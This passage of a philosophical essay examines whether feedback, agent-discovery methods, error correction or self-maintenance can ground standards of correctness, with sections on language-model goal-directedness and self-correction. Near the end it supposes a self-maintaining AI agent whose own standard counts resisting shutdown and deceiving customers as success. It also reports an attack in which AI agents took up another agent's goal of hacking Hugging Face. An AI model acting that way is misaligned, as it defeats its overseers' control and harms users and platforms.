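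The feedback account also has trouble when the heating element burns out. The gain drops to zero and the room falls to 5 degrees. Intuitively this is the heater's worst failure, but the loop no longer holds anything steady, so there is no controlled variable to measure the failure against. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, but the account alone gives no reason to say that the burnt-out heater still has the function of warming the room.

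### Testing for the controlled variable

Powers thought that many errors about purpose came from confusing what a system controls with what an observer cares about. Control systems control what they sense, in his view. People who build one for their own use must therefore make sure that its input depends strictly on the effect they want, and protect that input from everything else. He also gave a test for finding out what a system controls:

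1. Pick a quantity that the system might be controlling.
2. Apply a disturbance, and work out how far it would move the quantity if the system did nothing to oppose it.
3. Measure how far the quantity actually moves. If it moves that far, reject the candidate. If most of the effect disappears, keep it.
4. Check that the system senses the quantity, by blocking the sensor and seeing whether the control disappears.

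If the weather is the only disturbance, the room's temperature passes the first three steps, since a change of 5 degrees outside moves it by only half a degree. But a lamp that warms the sensor by 2 degrees, without warming the rest of the room, raises the reading by 0.2 degrees and lowers the room's temperature by 1.8. Without the feedback, the room's temperature would not have changed, so only the reading passes. Someone who just watched the heater for several winters might never have discovered this.

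Powers demonstrated the test on people. He put four bars of light on a screen, each with its own random disturbance, and gave the subject one handle, which pushed the first and third bars one way and the second and fourth the other. He asked the subject to pick a bar and hold it steady. All four bars moved whenever the handle did, so watching the handle did not show which one the subject had picked. The test identified the bar because it wandered far less than it would have if the handle movements had been unrelated to the disturbances. When that bar was covered with cardboard, the subject could no longer hold it steady, but covering any of the others made no difference.

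He then asked subjects to hold some other aspect of the display constant. They could keep two bars level with each other, or three bars in a straight line, while every bar wandered. Powers counted 16 quantities that a subject could control in this display, one at a time. The test can only rule out quantities that an experimenter has thought to propose, so one who had not thought of straight lines might have tested the four bars, found none of them steady, and concluded that the subject was controlling nothing.

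The test can also pick out a quantity too far inside the loop. Suppose a fault in the wire from the sensor to the comparator adds a small voltage. The loop cancels most of the effect on the voltage that reaches the comparator by shifting the voltage that leaves the sensor. The sensor's output then fails the test for the same reason the room did. If the experimenter allows every disturbance, the test will end at the comparator's input, which is not what an occupant would mean by the temperature.

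A heater that uses the middle reading from three sensors is less vulnerable to this. If one sensor reads 2 degrees high, the middle reading is still accurate and the room stays at 18.5. None of the three readings passes the test, because each can go wrong without the loop correcting it, but the room's temperature passes against any single fault. Two faulty sensors would still shift the temperature. So the loop controls the room's temperature against some disturbances but not others, and a natural account would have to identify which disturbances matter without appealing to the heater's purpose.

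Even when the controlled variable is clear, the experimenter and the subject may hold it to different standards. In a common kind of tracking experiment, the experimenter wants the subject to keep a pointer on a mark, and calls any distance between the two the error. Powers points out that the subject may be aiming at a different place. A pilot who wants to lose height can deliberately hold the artificial horizon above its centre mark without making an error by his own reference value. Powers calls such an internal reference value a purpose, and says that in machines the user sets it.

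The reference value passes the no-interpreter test even though a person chose it. If the user turns the dial from 20 to 22, the heater changes physically and starts to warm the room further, but nothing changes if she merely comes to think of it as set to 22. Which temperature the dial's position corresponds to is a separate question, as the faulty sensor showed.

### Human purposes, missing mice and cooling coffee

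Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly relying on human purposes. A torpedo's run may end with a hole in a ship, an empty fuel tank and a destroyed torpedo. People call the hole its goal, and an obvious reason is that navies build torpedoes to sink ships.

Feedback partly answers Taylor's objection. The torpedo turns to follow the ship, but it doesn't compensate if its fuel runs down faster than usual. This rules out an empty tank as the torpedo's goal without appealing to what a navy wants. It doesn't rule out the goal of keeping an engine's noise straight ahead. Choosing the ship over the noise still seems to require a human purpose or some natural fact besides the feedback.

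Taylor also attacked the essay's definitions, noting, for example, that they count a perfectly still object as behaving if things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, protested that he seemed to object to almost everything they had written. According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), they also extended purposeful behaviour to passive things such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. This makes purposefulness less useful as a source of standards. Near an iron pipe, a compass needle turns away from north because it aligns with the local magnetic field, as it always does. A hiker who follows it goes the wrong way, but the needle hasn't missed any final condition of its own.

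Israel Scheffler raised a different problem in 1959. The original essay requires signals from the goal, but a cat may wait for a mouse at an empty mousehole, where there is no mouse to send signals. Powers's version of control theory can answer this, because the loop compares its input with a reference value inside the system. A heater set to 20 degrees works in a house that has never been that warm, and a torpedo can chase a decoy that sounds like a ship. But this answer moves the goal from the ship to the torpedo's input, so by that standard a torpedo that reaches the decoy has made no error. Calling it a miss requires a fact that connects the noise with ships.

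Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that both sides in this dispute had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. The concept is less clear than it looks. Taylor explained negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose that behaviour. A hot cup of coffee fits this description, because losing heat cools it, which slows further heat loss. If feedback of this kind were enough for a standard of correctness, coffee that is still hot would be in error.

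*A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (Simon, 1976) groups Ernest Nagel's account of goal-directed systems with other attempts to explain goal-direction in terms that don't mention goals. Nagel required plasticity, where the system can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points, and persistence, where it compensates for disturbances along the way. Coffee seems to have both, since it ends at room temperature whether it starts hot or iced, and returns there after somebody reheats it. Nagel excluded such cases by also requiring that the variables involved be able to vary independently. The heater's variables can, because once someone cuts the sensor's wire, any reading can occur with any amount of heat. In the coffee, a law of physics ties the flow of heat to the temperature gap, so the two can't vary independently. Whether a thing contains a feedback loop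 can therefore be an objective question. But Nagel's conditions don't decide between the room's temperature and the sensor's reading, since in ordinary weather both meet them.

Hans Jonas thought that cybernetics left out concern for the outcome, which he considered more basic. A thermostat stays intact when it is switched off, but an animal has to keep acting to go on existing. Nahas finds a similar complaint in several continental philosophers of the period, who held that cybernetics had removed the agent who has a goal and benefits from reaching it.

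A defender can reply that a functional norm is only descriptive, so a thing can fail to meet it without caring. The thermostat may even meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's modest version of the ownership test, since the system itself uses the sensor's signal to run the heater. Jonas's objection is harder to answer when the heating element burns out. The heater loses nothing by going cold, and the feedback account offers no other reason to call this a failure. For an animal, self-maintenance might provide a reason to call a breakdown a failure.

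### Changing what an action does

Powers's test disturbs a quantity without changing the system's connection to the world, whereas *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing that connection. Roughly, the paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for blocking the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

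The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse now chooses left, the cheese was a reason for its earlier choices.

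The formal version separates object-level variables, such as where the mouse goes on one trial, from mechanism variables, such as how slippery the ice is or which rule the mouse follows. Given the results of enough experiments on both kinds, an algorithm identifies which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms are correct under stated assumptions, including that the experimenter already has a list of variables and a way to measure and set each one.

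An ordinary thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat won't adapt, and the colder the room gets, the harder the cooler will run. But designers who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the training process in reinforcement learning is also an agent, but in general the learnt policy isn't, because it no longer adapts after training.

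Including the creation process changes the heater's objective. Designers who knew that the sensor would read 2 degrees high would have raised the reference value to 22, which brings the room back to 18.5. The combined system therefore adapts to keep the room temperature stable, whereas the thermostat alone keeps the sensor reading stable. Most people wanted this answer, but for a thermostat it depends on the designers' intentions, so it fails the clean-base test. A training program might do better, since it can adapt a policy without having intentions.

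The choice of variables also matters. If an experimenter leaves out the sensor's reading, no experiment can show that the thermostat depends on the reading rather than on the room's temperature. The experimenter therefore has to know what to measure, but this isn't quite the same as needing an interpreter, because once a variable is included, the experiments settle how the system responds to it.

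### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the question of whether something is an agent with a score. They follow Dennett in treating a system as having a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict what it does. An experimenter chooses which variables might be decisions and supplies a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each level of success that a policy could reach, the method finds the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume as little else as possible. It then picks whichever of these policies best predicts the observed decisions. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement over guessing at random. For a single decision among n acts,

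MEG = max over b of E[log p_b(act | situation)] − log(1/n).

Here p_b is the predicted probability of the act, E is the average over what the system actually does, and b measures how closely its choices follow the utility function, as it did for the system at the fork.

A mouse that can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time has a MEG of 0.19. The best available prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference between the two. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

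MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any outcome that its decisions can't affect. This rules out many candidate goals without relying on anyone's opinion. A mouse, for example, can't be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather. They also prove that multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves the score unchanged, so a policy that does as badly as possible by some goal scores as high as one that does as well as possible. The system that turns left 90 times in 100 scores 0.37 for both the goal of going left and the goal of going right. They mention that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. This would favour the usual reading, but only by assuming that the system isn't trying to do what it mostly avoids.

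An experimenter with no particular goal in mind can use MEG to search a whole class of utility functions, but somebody still has to choose the class. The score also can't distinguish between goals that always coincide, such as a warm room and a high reading on an accurate sensor, or the coin and the end of the level in the game that the CoinRun agent learned to play. It measures how strongly the behaviour is directed towards some goal, but a naturalist needs to know which goal that is.

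Researchers who test language models often supply the goal themselves. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They estimate a model's abilities from subtasks, then test how fully it uses those abilities in a larger task that combines them, such as one that requires gathering information and carrying out a plan. This distinguishes a model that can't, for example, measure carefully from one that can but doesn't. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed.

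This is useful evidence about how models use their abilities, but the experimenters set the standard. A low score shows that a model is not fully pursuing the goal in its instructions, but it doesn't distinguish a model that is fully pursuing some other goal from one that has no goal at all.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents' behaviour, examines their internal representations, and explains why behaviour alone may not be enough to identify an agent's goal. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can in principle identify the goal by designing environments and watching what the agent does in them, if the agent maximises utility perfectly, generalises perfectly to each new environment, and everything relevant is observable. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. The paper also reports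 a proof that gaps between an agent's internal model of the world and the real environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals. For example, if the heater is set to 20 but its sensor reads two degrees too high, it heats the room exactly as an accurate heater set to 18 would.

### Reference values in a network with fixed weights

The weights of a deployed network normally stay fixed, but its behaviour can still change. If a user tells a language model that a command now archives files instead of deleting them, the model may start to choose different commands. A system that adapts in this way could satisfy Kenton and colleagues' definition without any change to its weights, although their verdict on learnt policies might suggest that a network with fixed weights can't have a goal.

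A network with fixed weights can still be part of a feedback loop, just as a thermostat with fixed wiring can. The network's outputs only have to affect its later inputs. An image classifier that labels a pile of photographs doesn't change the photographs, so its loop gain is zero and the feedback account provides no standard for it. A language model that runs a program, reads the result and then edits the program is part of a loop, although nothing in the network still computes its training loss.

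It is harder to say whether such a loop has a reference value. Let a single artificial neuron run the heater by multiplying the sensor's reading by −9 and adding 180:

heat = 180 − 9s.

The heater behaves as before, but the number 20 no longer appears. We can recover it by rewriting the rule as 9(20 − s). We can also rewrite the rule as 13.5 + 9(18.5 − s), which describes a heater with a reference value of 18.5 that normally supplies 13.5 degrees of warming and adjusts from there. The two formulas give the same heat for every reading, but a room at 18.5 is 1.5 degrees too cold under the first and exactly right under the second.

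The original thermostat had a dial and a comparator, which gave some reason to prefer the first formula. The neuron has no separate dial or comparator. Zero heat is at least a special output for a heater, because it means the heater is off, and that favours 20. A language model outputs probabilities for tokens, and it is much less obvious which probabilities would count as making no correction.

The reference value may instead be an input. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes policies of this kind, in which the probability of each act depends on what has happened so far and on a given goal, ψ. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal, up to some level of complexity, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The standard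 changes with ψ while the weights stay the same, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the target temperature without changing the wiring.

A prompt can play this role for a language model, and it needn't come from a person. *Math for AI safety* (2026) rejects the old objection that software has no goals of its own, only those of its human operator. Its example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site. The paper still leaves precise definitions of goal and belief for mathematicians to work out.

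When the target comes from a prompt instead of a dial, the standard also depends on what the prompt's words mean. Suppose a user asks a language model to keep the room at 20 degrees, and the model controls the heater so that the sensor reading stays at 20. The sensor reads 2 degrees high, so the room is at 18. There is no error by the loop's standard, but there is one by the prompt's, provided that "the room" in the prompt refers to the room and not to the reading. The user's understanding of the words could settle what they refer to, but then the user is the interpreter. If the words are to have this meaning for the model itself, something other than the feedback loop has to explain how they got it.

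## Finding a standard in error correction and self-maintenance

Disk drives, digital radios and living cells detect errors in what they store or copy and repair many of them automatically. A heater only reduces the gap between a reading and a set point, but an error-correcting system restores a message to what it was supposed to be. It might therefore seem to have its own standard of correctness.

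### Three bits and a codebook

Suppose a sender wants to send one bit over a noisy line that flips each bit with probability 0.1. She sends the bit three times, as 000 or 111. These strings are the codewords, and the list of them is the codebook. A circuit at the other end replaces each string it receives with the codeword that differs from it in the fewest places, so it corrects 110 to 111.

The correction fails if the noise flips two or three of the bits. The probability of this is

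3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

A bit sent on its own would arrive wrong 10 per cent of the time, so the code removes nearly three-quarters of the errors. But it also introduces some. The string 110 can come from 111 by one flip, with probability 0.081, or from 000 by two flips, with probability 0.009. If the sender uses both codewords equally often, correcting 110 to 111 is right nine times in ten. In the tenth case, the sender sent 000, and the circuit turns a string with two wrong bits into one with three, even though it is working perfectly. It also cannot detect the error when noise flips all three bits, because the result is a codeword.

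Now suppose the codewords are 110 and 001. They also differ in all three places, so a circuit that corrects to the nearest codeword still fails with probability 0.028. But 110 now needs no correction, and if 111 arrives, the circuit changes it to 110. Whether a string contains an error therefore depends on the codebook, which sets the standard that the circuit applies.

An engineer can find out which codebook a circuit applies by feeding it all eight three-bit strings and seeing which ones it leaves unchanged. This doesn't require an interpreter. But if a gate fails and the circuit now leaves 110 unchanged as well, the engineer can't tell from the test whether the circuit is broken or is a working circuit for an odd codebook with three words. The circuit also can't detect whether it has the right codebook. If the sender uses 110 and 001 while the receiver corrects to 000 and 111, the receiver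 will alter every message, even on a line with no noise.

Cells correct errors even though nobody wrote a codebook for them. When a bacterium copies its DNA, the copying enzyme sometimes puts the base T opposite a G, where a C belongs. Repair proteins recognise the misshapen pair, but its shape doesn't show which base is wrong. Replacing the T with a C would restore the original sequence, whereas replacing the G with an A would make the mutation permanent. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* distinguishes the two strands by chemical tags called methyl groups, which it attaches to new DNA only some time after copying. Until then, only the old strand has tags. The repair proteins cut out part of the untagged strand, and an enzyme fills the gap using the old strand as a template.

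The old strand serves as the codebook, and it too can be wrong. If it carries a mutation that disables a gene, the repair system preserves the mutation and removes a copying error that would have made the gene work again. The repair system enforces agreement with the old strand, but the chemistry of repair doesn't explain why that agreement should count as correct. To explain that, a biologist has to look at what the DNA does for the bacterium, or at why selection kept the repair genes.

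### Errors that a system can detect

Bickhard argues in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* that any theory of representation must explain how a system can detect its own errors. Animals change their behavior when it goes wrong, and they learn from the error. They could do neither if only an outside observer could detect their errors.

An old sceptical argument concludes that nobody can detect their own errors. To check whether a representation is true, an organism would have to compare it with the world, but it has no access to the world except through more representations. Bickhard, in *The Interactivist Model*, replies that the organism can compare something else. His account, applied to a frog hunting flies, goes as follows:

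1. The frog's eyes respond to a difference in its surroundings. This response doesn't yet represent anything.
2. The response sets up an indication that a certain action is possible, such as flicking the tongue to the left and eating.
3. The indication presupposes that the surroundings are of a kind in which this action would succeed. Bickhard calls such conditions dynamic presuppositions, and he takes them to be the content of the representation.
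4. The frog flicks its tongue. If the action doesn't go as anticipated, the content was false, and the frog can use the mismatch to guide what it does next.

The anticipated course of the action and its actual course are both processes in the frog, so the frog can compare them without stepping outside itself.

This explains how an animal can discover that something has gone wrong, but an action can go as anticipated even though its presuppositions are false. Bickhard's simplest example is a bacterium that keeps swimming if the sugar concentration is rising and tumbles in a random direction if the concentration is falling. Suppose somebody puts it in a gradient of a substance that triggers its sugar sensors but provides no energy. The bacterium swims as usual. It is in error, because its swimming presupposes food and there isn't any, but its steering doesn't detect the error. Bickhard can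 accept this example, since he requires only that systems sometimes detect their errors. But then something other than detection must make it true that the swimming presupposes food rather than just a substance that triggers the sensors.

A checker also needs a standard. A circuit in the frog that registers failure could itself be faulty, and a second circuit that checked the first would need checking too. Bickhard discusses a similar regress about meaning. Three dots stand for "s" in Morse code only because people already understand the dots, the letter and the connection between them. If every representation got its content this way, each would need an interpreter whose own representations needed another interpreter. He concludes that some representations must have their content by nature, just as an arc of a circle couldn't be that arc with a different centre. He thinks actions are related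 in this way to the conditions under which they would succeed.

This stops the regress only if there is a fact about what counts as success. Bickhard makes the same point against Robert Cummins, who held that a structure can represent anything that shares it. In Cummins's example, a toy car steers by a peg that follows a slot in a card, and a card whose slot matches the turns of a maze will guide the car through the maze. Bickhard objects that the goal of getting through is only the observer's assumption. If the goal were to hit the wall at a certain point, the same card would be wrong.

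### Systems that keep themselves going

Bickhard's answer for living things starts from two ways something can last. An atom stays as it is unless enough energy strikes it, and it can last for billions of years in isolation. A candle flame lasts only while matter and energy flow through it, because it is far from thermodynamic equilibrium, the state in which such flows have run down. The flame helps keep itself burning by melting and vaporising wax, staying hot enough for combustion, and creating an air current that brings in oxygen. This is a simple form of self-maintenance. A bacterium does more, because it changes what it does when its conditions change. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance.

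On this view, a process serves a function for a system if it helps keep the system going. A part has a function if other processes in the system depend on what it does. A kidney has the function of filtering blood because the other organs depend on something in that position to filter it. Wayne Christensen and Bickhard developed this account in 2002 as a rival to theories that base functions on past selection. They objected that a history of selection makes no difference to what an organ can do now.

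Self-maintenance ends the regress of checkers because a bacterium that swims the wrong way for long enough starves and ceases to exist, and no checker has to certify that this is a failure for it. Self-maintenance also accounts for breakdowns better than feedback does. When a heart stops, the brain and liver still depend on circulating blood for the few minutes they survive, so the heart still has a function it is failing to perform. A burnt-out heater, by contrast, has no other parts whose survival depends on its warmth.

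Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) give a more exact definition. They say that a system has organisational closure when its activity helps to maintain the conditions that the activity itself requires. A type of trait T has a function in a system S, with organisation O, if and only if:

- T contributes to maintaining O;
- O exerts constraints that help to produce and maintain T;
- S is organisationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

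The heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the organism alive by pumping blood, the organism builds and maintains it, and the organism produces other parts that do different jobs. A flame meets the demand for closure, but its ingredients all contribute to a single pattern, so its parts have no functions. Mossio and colleagues nevertheless hold that closure is enough for norms, because a system with closure "must" behave in a certain way or cease to exist. By this reasoning, a candle flame that gutters in a draught falls short of a norm. The philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure occurs in many simple systems that nobody would call alive. Those who reject norms for flames could require differentiation for norms as well as for functions, but they would then have to explain why having parts that do different jobs turns a condition of existence into a standard.

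The definition has more trouble with lasting damage. Mossio and colleagues point out that a body can sometimes make up for a broken part by changing to a different organisation that no longer needs it. If someone's body adjusted in this way to a damaged pineal gland, the gland would contribute nothing to her current organisation, yet a doctor would still say that it was failing to secrete melatonin. The definition is about types of trait, so a defender could reply that pineal glands in general contribute to the people who have them. But something must then make the damaged tissue a pineal gland, and the obvious candidate is its ancestry, which would mean that the account relies on history after all.

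### Conflicts between habits

Most mistakes don't threaten anybody's life, so Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for norms in the organisation of behaviour as well as in the body. They argue that a habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but an animal has a network of habits that support or interfere with one another, and this network also needs maintaining. Goals connect particular movements to the upkeep of the network. For example, someone gets a glass in order to have a drink, and may have the drink in order to be a good host.

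Barandiaran and Rama require goal-directed behaviour to begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances and obstacles, and end in a way that depends on whether it succeeded. After a failure, the agent might try again differently, or give up and turn to something else that fits its wider goals. A washing machine that repeats the same cycle because of a fault does neither. Barandiaran and Rama define errors as failures of coordination between habits, or between habits and goals. They reject the simple view that a goal is whatever state a system tends to settle into, because then no system could fail and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death.

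Their main example is the A-not-B error, which the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there. After at least three such trials, the experimenter hides the toy at B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. More trials at A make the error more likely, and it usually disappears at around 12 months. Infants rarely make a robust error when the experiment tests where they look rather than where they reach, and they do better if they stand to search after sitting for the earlier trials.

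Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a conflict between two tendencies. The infant's motor memory pulls towards A, while short-term memory of the hiding pulls towards B. The infant may look at B while reaching for A. This describes well what goes wrong, but a conflict alone doesn't show which side is in error, just as a mismatch in DNA doesn't show which base to replace. The reach succeeds by the standard of the habit, which requires only that the habit be repeated. Barandiaran and Rama count it as an error because the reach was a means of getting the toy.

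There is some independent evidence that the infant wants the toy. After searching in the wrong place, infants look at the people around them more, which suggests that they expected to find it. It would also help to know whether they then go straight to B. Barandiaran and Rama found few published records of this, though experimenters told them that some infants do. They also cite developmental research suggesting that repeating an old reach is a necessary step towards more flexible behaviour. The reach to A might then be an error as a way of getting the toy but a healthy part of learning to reach.

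### Whose maintenance counts?

On these accounts, an artefact such as a calculator violates no standard of its own when it prints 5 for 57 + 68, because it doesn't produce its own parts or keep itself going. Barandiaran and Rama accept this awkward consequence, and say that designers and users assign artefacts their purposes from outside. Nahas goes further, arguing that artefact functions make sense only in relation to agents. In his view, stating an artefact's function explains why it takes part in some goal-directed activity, by saying how it contributes to an agent's goal.

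Some artefacts are harder to classify. A pacemaker helps keep a body alive, but the body didn't build it and doesn't repair it, so it fails the second condition in Mossio and colleagues' definition. By Bickhard's looser definition it does have a function, because the patient's circulation depends on it. Even the calculator might have a function indirectly. Barandiaran and Rama include tools among the things that sustain a person's network of habits, and a shopkeeper's routines may depend on correct sums. The 5 would then be an error whatever she thought the machine was for, because it would disrupt her stock-taking. But the standard would belong to the shopkeeper's way of life, not to the calculator.

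Functions of this kind also depend on which system one considers. Bickhard notes that a heart may serve a function for a parasite while being dysfunctional for the host. Similarly, a tumour that makes the body grow new blood vessels is maintaining itself, so by Bickhard's definition the vessel growth serves a function for the tumour, although it may kill the patient. "Correct" by this standard therefore can't be taken to mean good, safe or even true, since a comforting false belief may help someone survive an illness. This doesn't refute Bickhard's account, because a functional norm is a description rather than a command.

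Conversely, some acts that look functional destroy the animal that performs them. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. An organisational theorist can say that the sting helps to maintain the colony, but then has to decide when the system is the bee and when it is the colony. Self-maintaining systems don't always have clear boundaries. Bickhard concedes that a flame has none and that its atoms are always changing. This vagueness may be harmless when the system has the same needs wherever the boundary is drawn, as when a bacterium needs sugar regardless of exactly where it ends. The choice of boundary matters when it changes what the system needs, as it does with a tumour and its host.

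### Language models that check their own answers

Language models can review and change their answers, which looks like the error detection that Bickhard asks for. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.9 per cent to 75.1 after one review and 74.7 after two, while GPT-4's fell from 95.5 to 91.5 and then 89.0. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after the first review. Scores fell because the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

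Huang and colleagues got very different results when they used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising. GPT-3.5 then rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent on the mathematics problems and from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA. But much of the improvement came from the key, which served as an error-correcting codebook that the model itself doesn't have. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the remaining options would raise the score from 75.8 to about 88 per cent after two revisions.

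*Self-Correction Bench* (Ken Tsui, 2025) separates the ability to recognise an error from the tendency to correct one's own. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and tested whether the model would correct it. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average "blind spot" was 64.5 per cent, meaning that they corrected errors in their own answers far less often than identical errors from a user. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The models could therefore detect many of these errors, but usually didn't correct them without the added word. Tsui suggests that the training text is partly responsible, because people seldom publish their mistakes together with the corrections. However, Tsui inserted the errors himself, and models may find it harder to recognise errors they produce.

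Training can improve self-correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at competition problems from the MATH dataset. Before the training, its score fell from 52.6 per cent on the first attempt to 41.4 on the second. Afterwards, it rose from 60.0 to 64.4. The reward depended on whether the model's answers matched the answer key. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, often learn in a similar way. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that an early version of its reasoning model R1 began to go back over its own steps during reinforcement learning, although the company had not trained it on examples of this.

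After training, such a model can correct an answer without consulting the key, just as the circuit can correct 110 without anyone looking up the codewords. So it is no longer true that language models can't correct themselves. But if the key had given only the last digit of every sum, the same training would probably have taught the model to revise 125 to 5. The experiments measure how well models apply a standard the experimenters chose, and they don't show that the model's own activity makes that standard the right one.

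A model that can act on its surroundings comes closer to fitting Bickhard's account. If it writes a program that it predicts will print 125, runs it and gets 5, its prediction has failed and it can respond. But either the program or the prediction could be wrong, and Bickhard would still ask what the model has at stake in getting it right.

### What an AI system could maintain

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, assess AI from the standpoint of enactivism, a school of thought on which perception and thinking are skilled activities of organisms that maintain themselves. They ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and separately whether the criteria come from the system itself. Their answers differ by kind of system:

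| Kind of system | How it evaluates its behaviour | Where the criteria come from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning and language models | It doesn't; evaluation requires an outside signal | Labels and text that people produced |
| Symbolic planners | They check whether stated conditions hold | Goals fixed in advance |
| Control systems, such as a heater | They track their distance from a target | A target fixed in advance |
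| Reinforcement learning | The agent judges whole courses of action by their results | A reward function from outside |
| Agents with intrinsic motivation | They use internal signals, such as progress in predicting their surroundings | Partly the agent's own experience |

Rafiee and Sutton conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". Their claim that language models can't evaluate their outputs without outside signals is too strong, given how well some models now correct errors on their own. Their point about criteria is more persuasive, but it combines two issues. Engineers who write a reward function help cause a standard, but that alone doesn't make them its interpreters. The enactivist adds that the criteria should arise from the system's need to maintain itself.

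A deployed language model doesn't need to maintain itself to persist. Its weights are a file on a disk, which, like an atom and unlike a flame, lasts without a supply of energy. Somebody can switch off the power for a year, start the model again and find it unchanged. The computation does need electricity and cooling, but people and other machines provide them, much as pumps can keep a chemical reaction going in a vat. If the model gives a wrong date, its weights are no less likely to survive.

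Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, but suggest it might involve battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps its battery charged by returning to its charger. Like the bacterium, it changes what it does as conditions change, switching between cleaning and charging. But a flat battery doesn't destroy the robot, and the robot doesn't make or repair its parts. So charging is correct by the system's own standard only if we treat the robot's activity, rather than the robot itself, as the system.

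Homeostatic agents, which have variables like hunger or temperature to keep within bounds, take this idea further. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin define reward as a reduction in drive, which measures how far the agent's internal state is from its set point:

reward = drive before the act − drive after it.

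With a single variable, drive can be the distance from the set point. If a robot's set point is a charge of 80 per cent, going from 40 to 60 reduces the drive from 40 to 20 and gives a reward of 20. Going from 80 to 100 raises the drive from 0 to 20 and gives a reward of -20. This ties reward to the state of the body, but a programmer could set the target to 10 per cent, and the robot would keep its battery nearly empty just as successfully. A badly wrong set point tends to kill an animal, whereas a simulated agent "dies" at zero energy only because the program includes a rule that ends the run.

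Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio make a more demanding proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They suggest building robots from soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors throughout the body to detect the damage, so that the robots have to act to preserve themselves. A tear in such a robot would threaten its continued operation regardless of its code. The robot still wouldn't meet Mossio and colleagues' criteria unless its organisation also produced and maintained its parts. Self-healing skin would be a step in that direction.

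Learned competence may be the most promising candidate for software. In many neural networks that keep learning after deployment, new learning overwrites old skills (catastrophic forgetting). A skill may then last only if the agent keeps getting into situations where it practises that skill. This is close to Barandiaran and Rama's picture of habits that survive through their own repetition. An act that led the agent to lose many of its skills could then count as a failure by the standard of the network of skills. A model with fixed weights can't lose its skills this way. Even in an agent that can, a bad habit would maintain itself just as well as a good one, so the account would need the skills to depend on one another, not just to last.

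An agent might also come to keep itself running, for example by earning money to pay for its computing and repairing its software. If it depended on these activities to continue, it would meet much of the organisational definition, although people would still make its chips. Its own standard might then differ greatly from its users'. Letting someone shut it down would be a failure by that standard, while deceiving a customer to keep earning money could be a success. If the agent got a date wrong and this didn't affect its ability to keep running, self-maintenance would give no reason to call the answer an error.

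## Finding a standard in a history of selection

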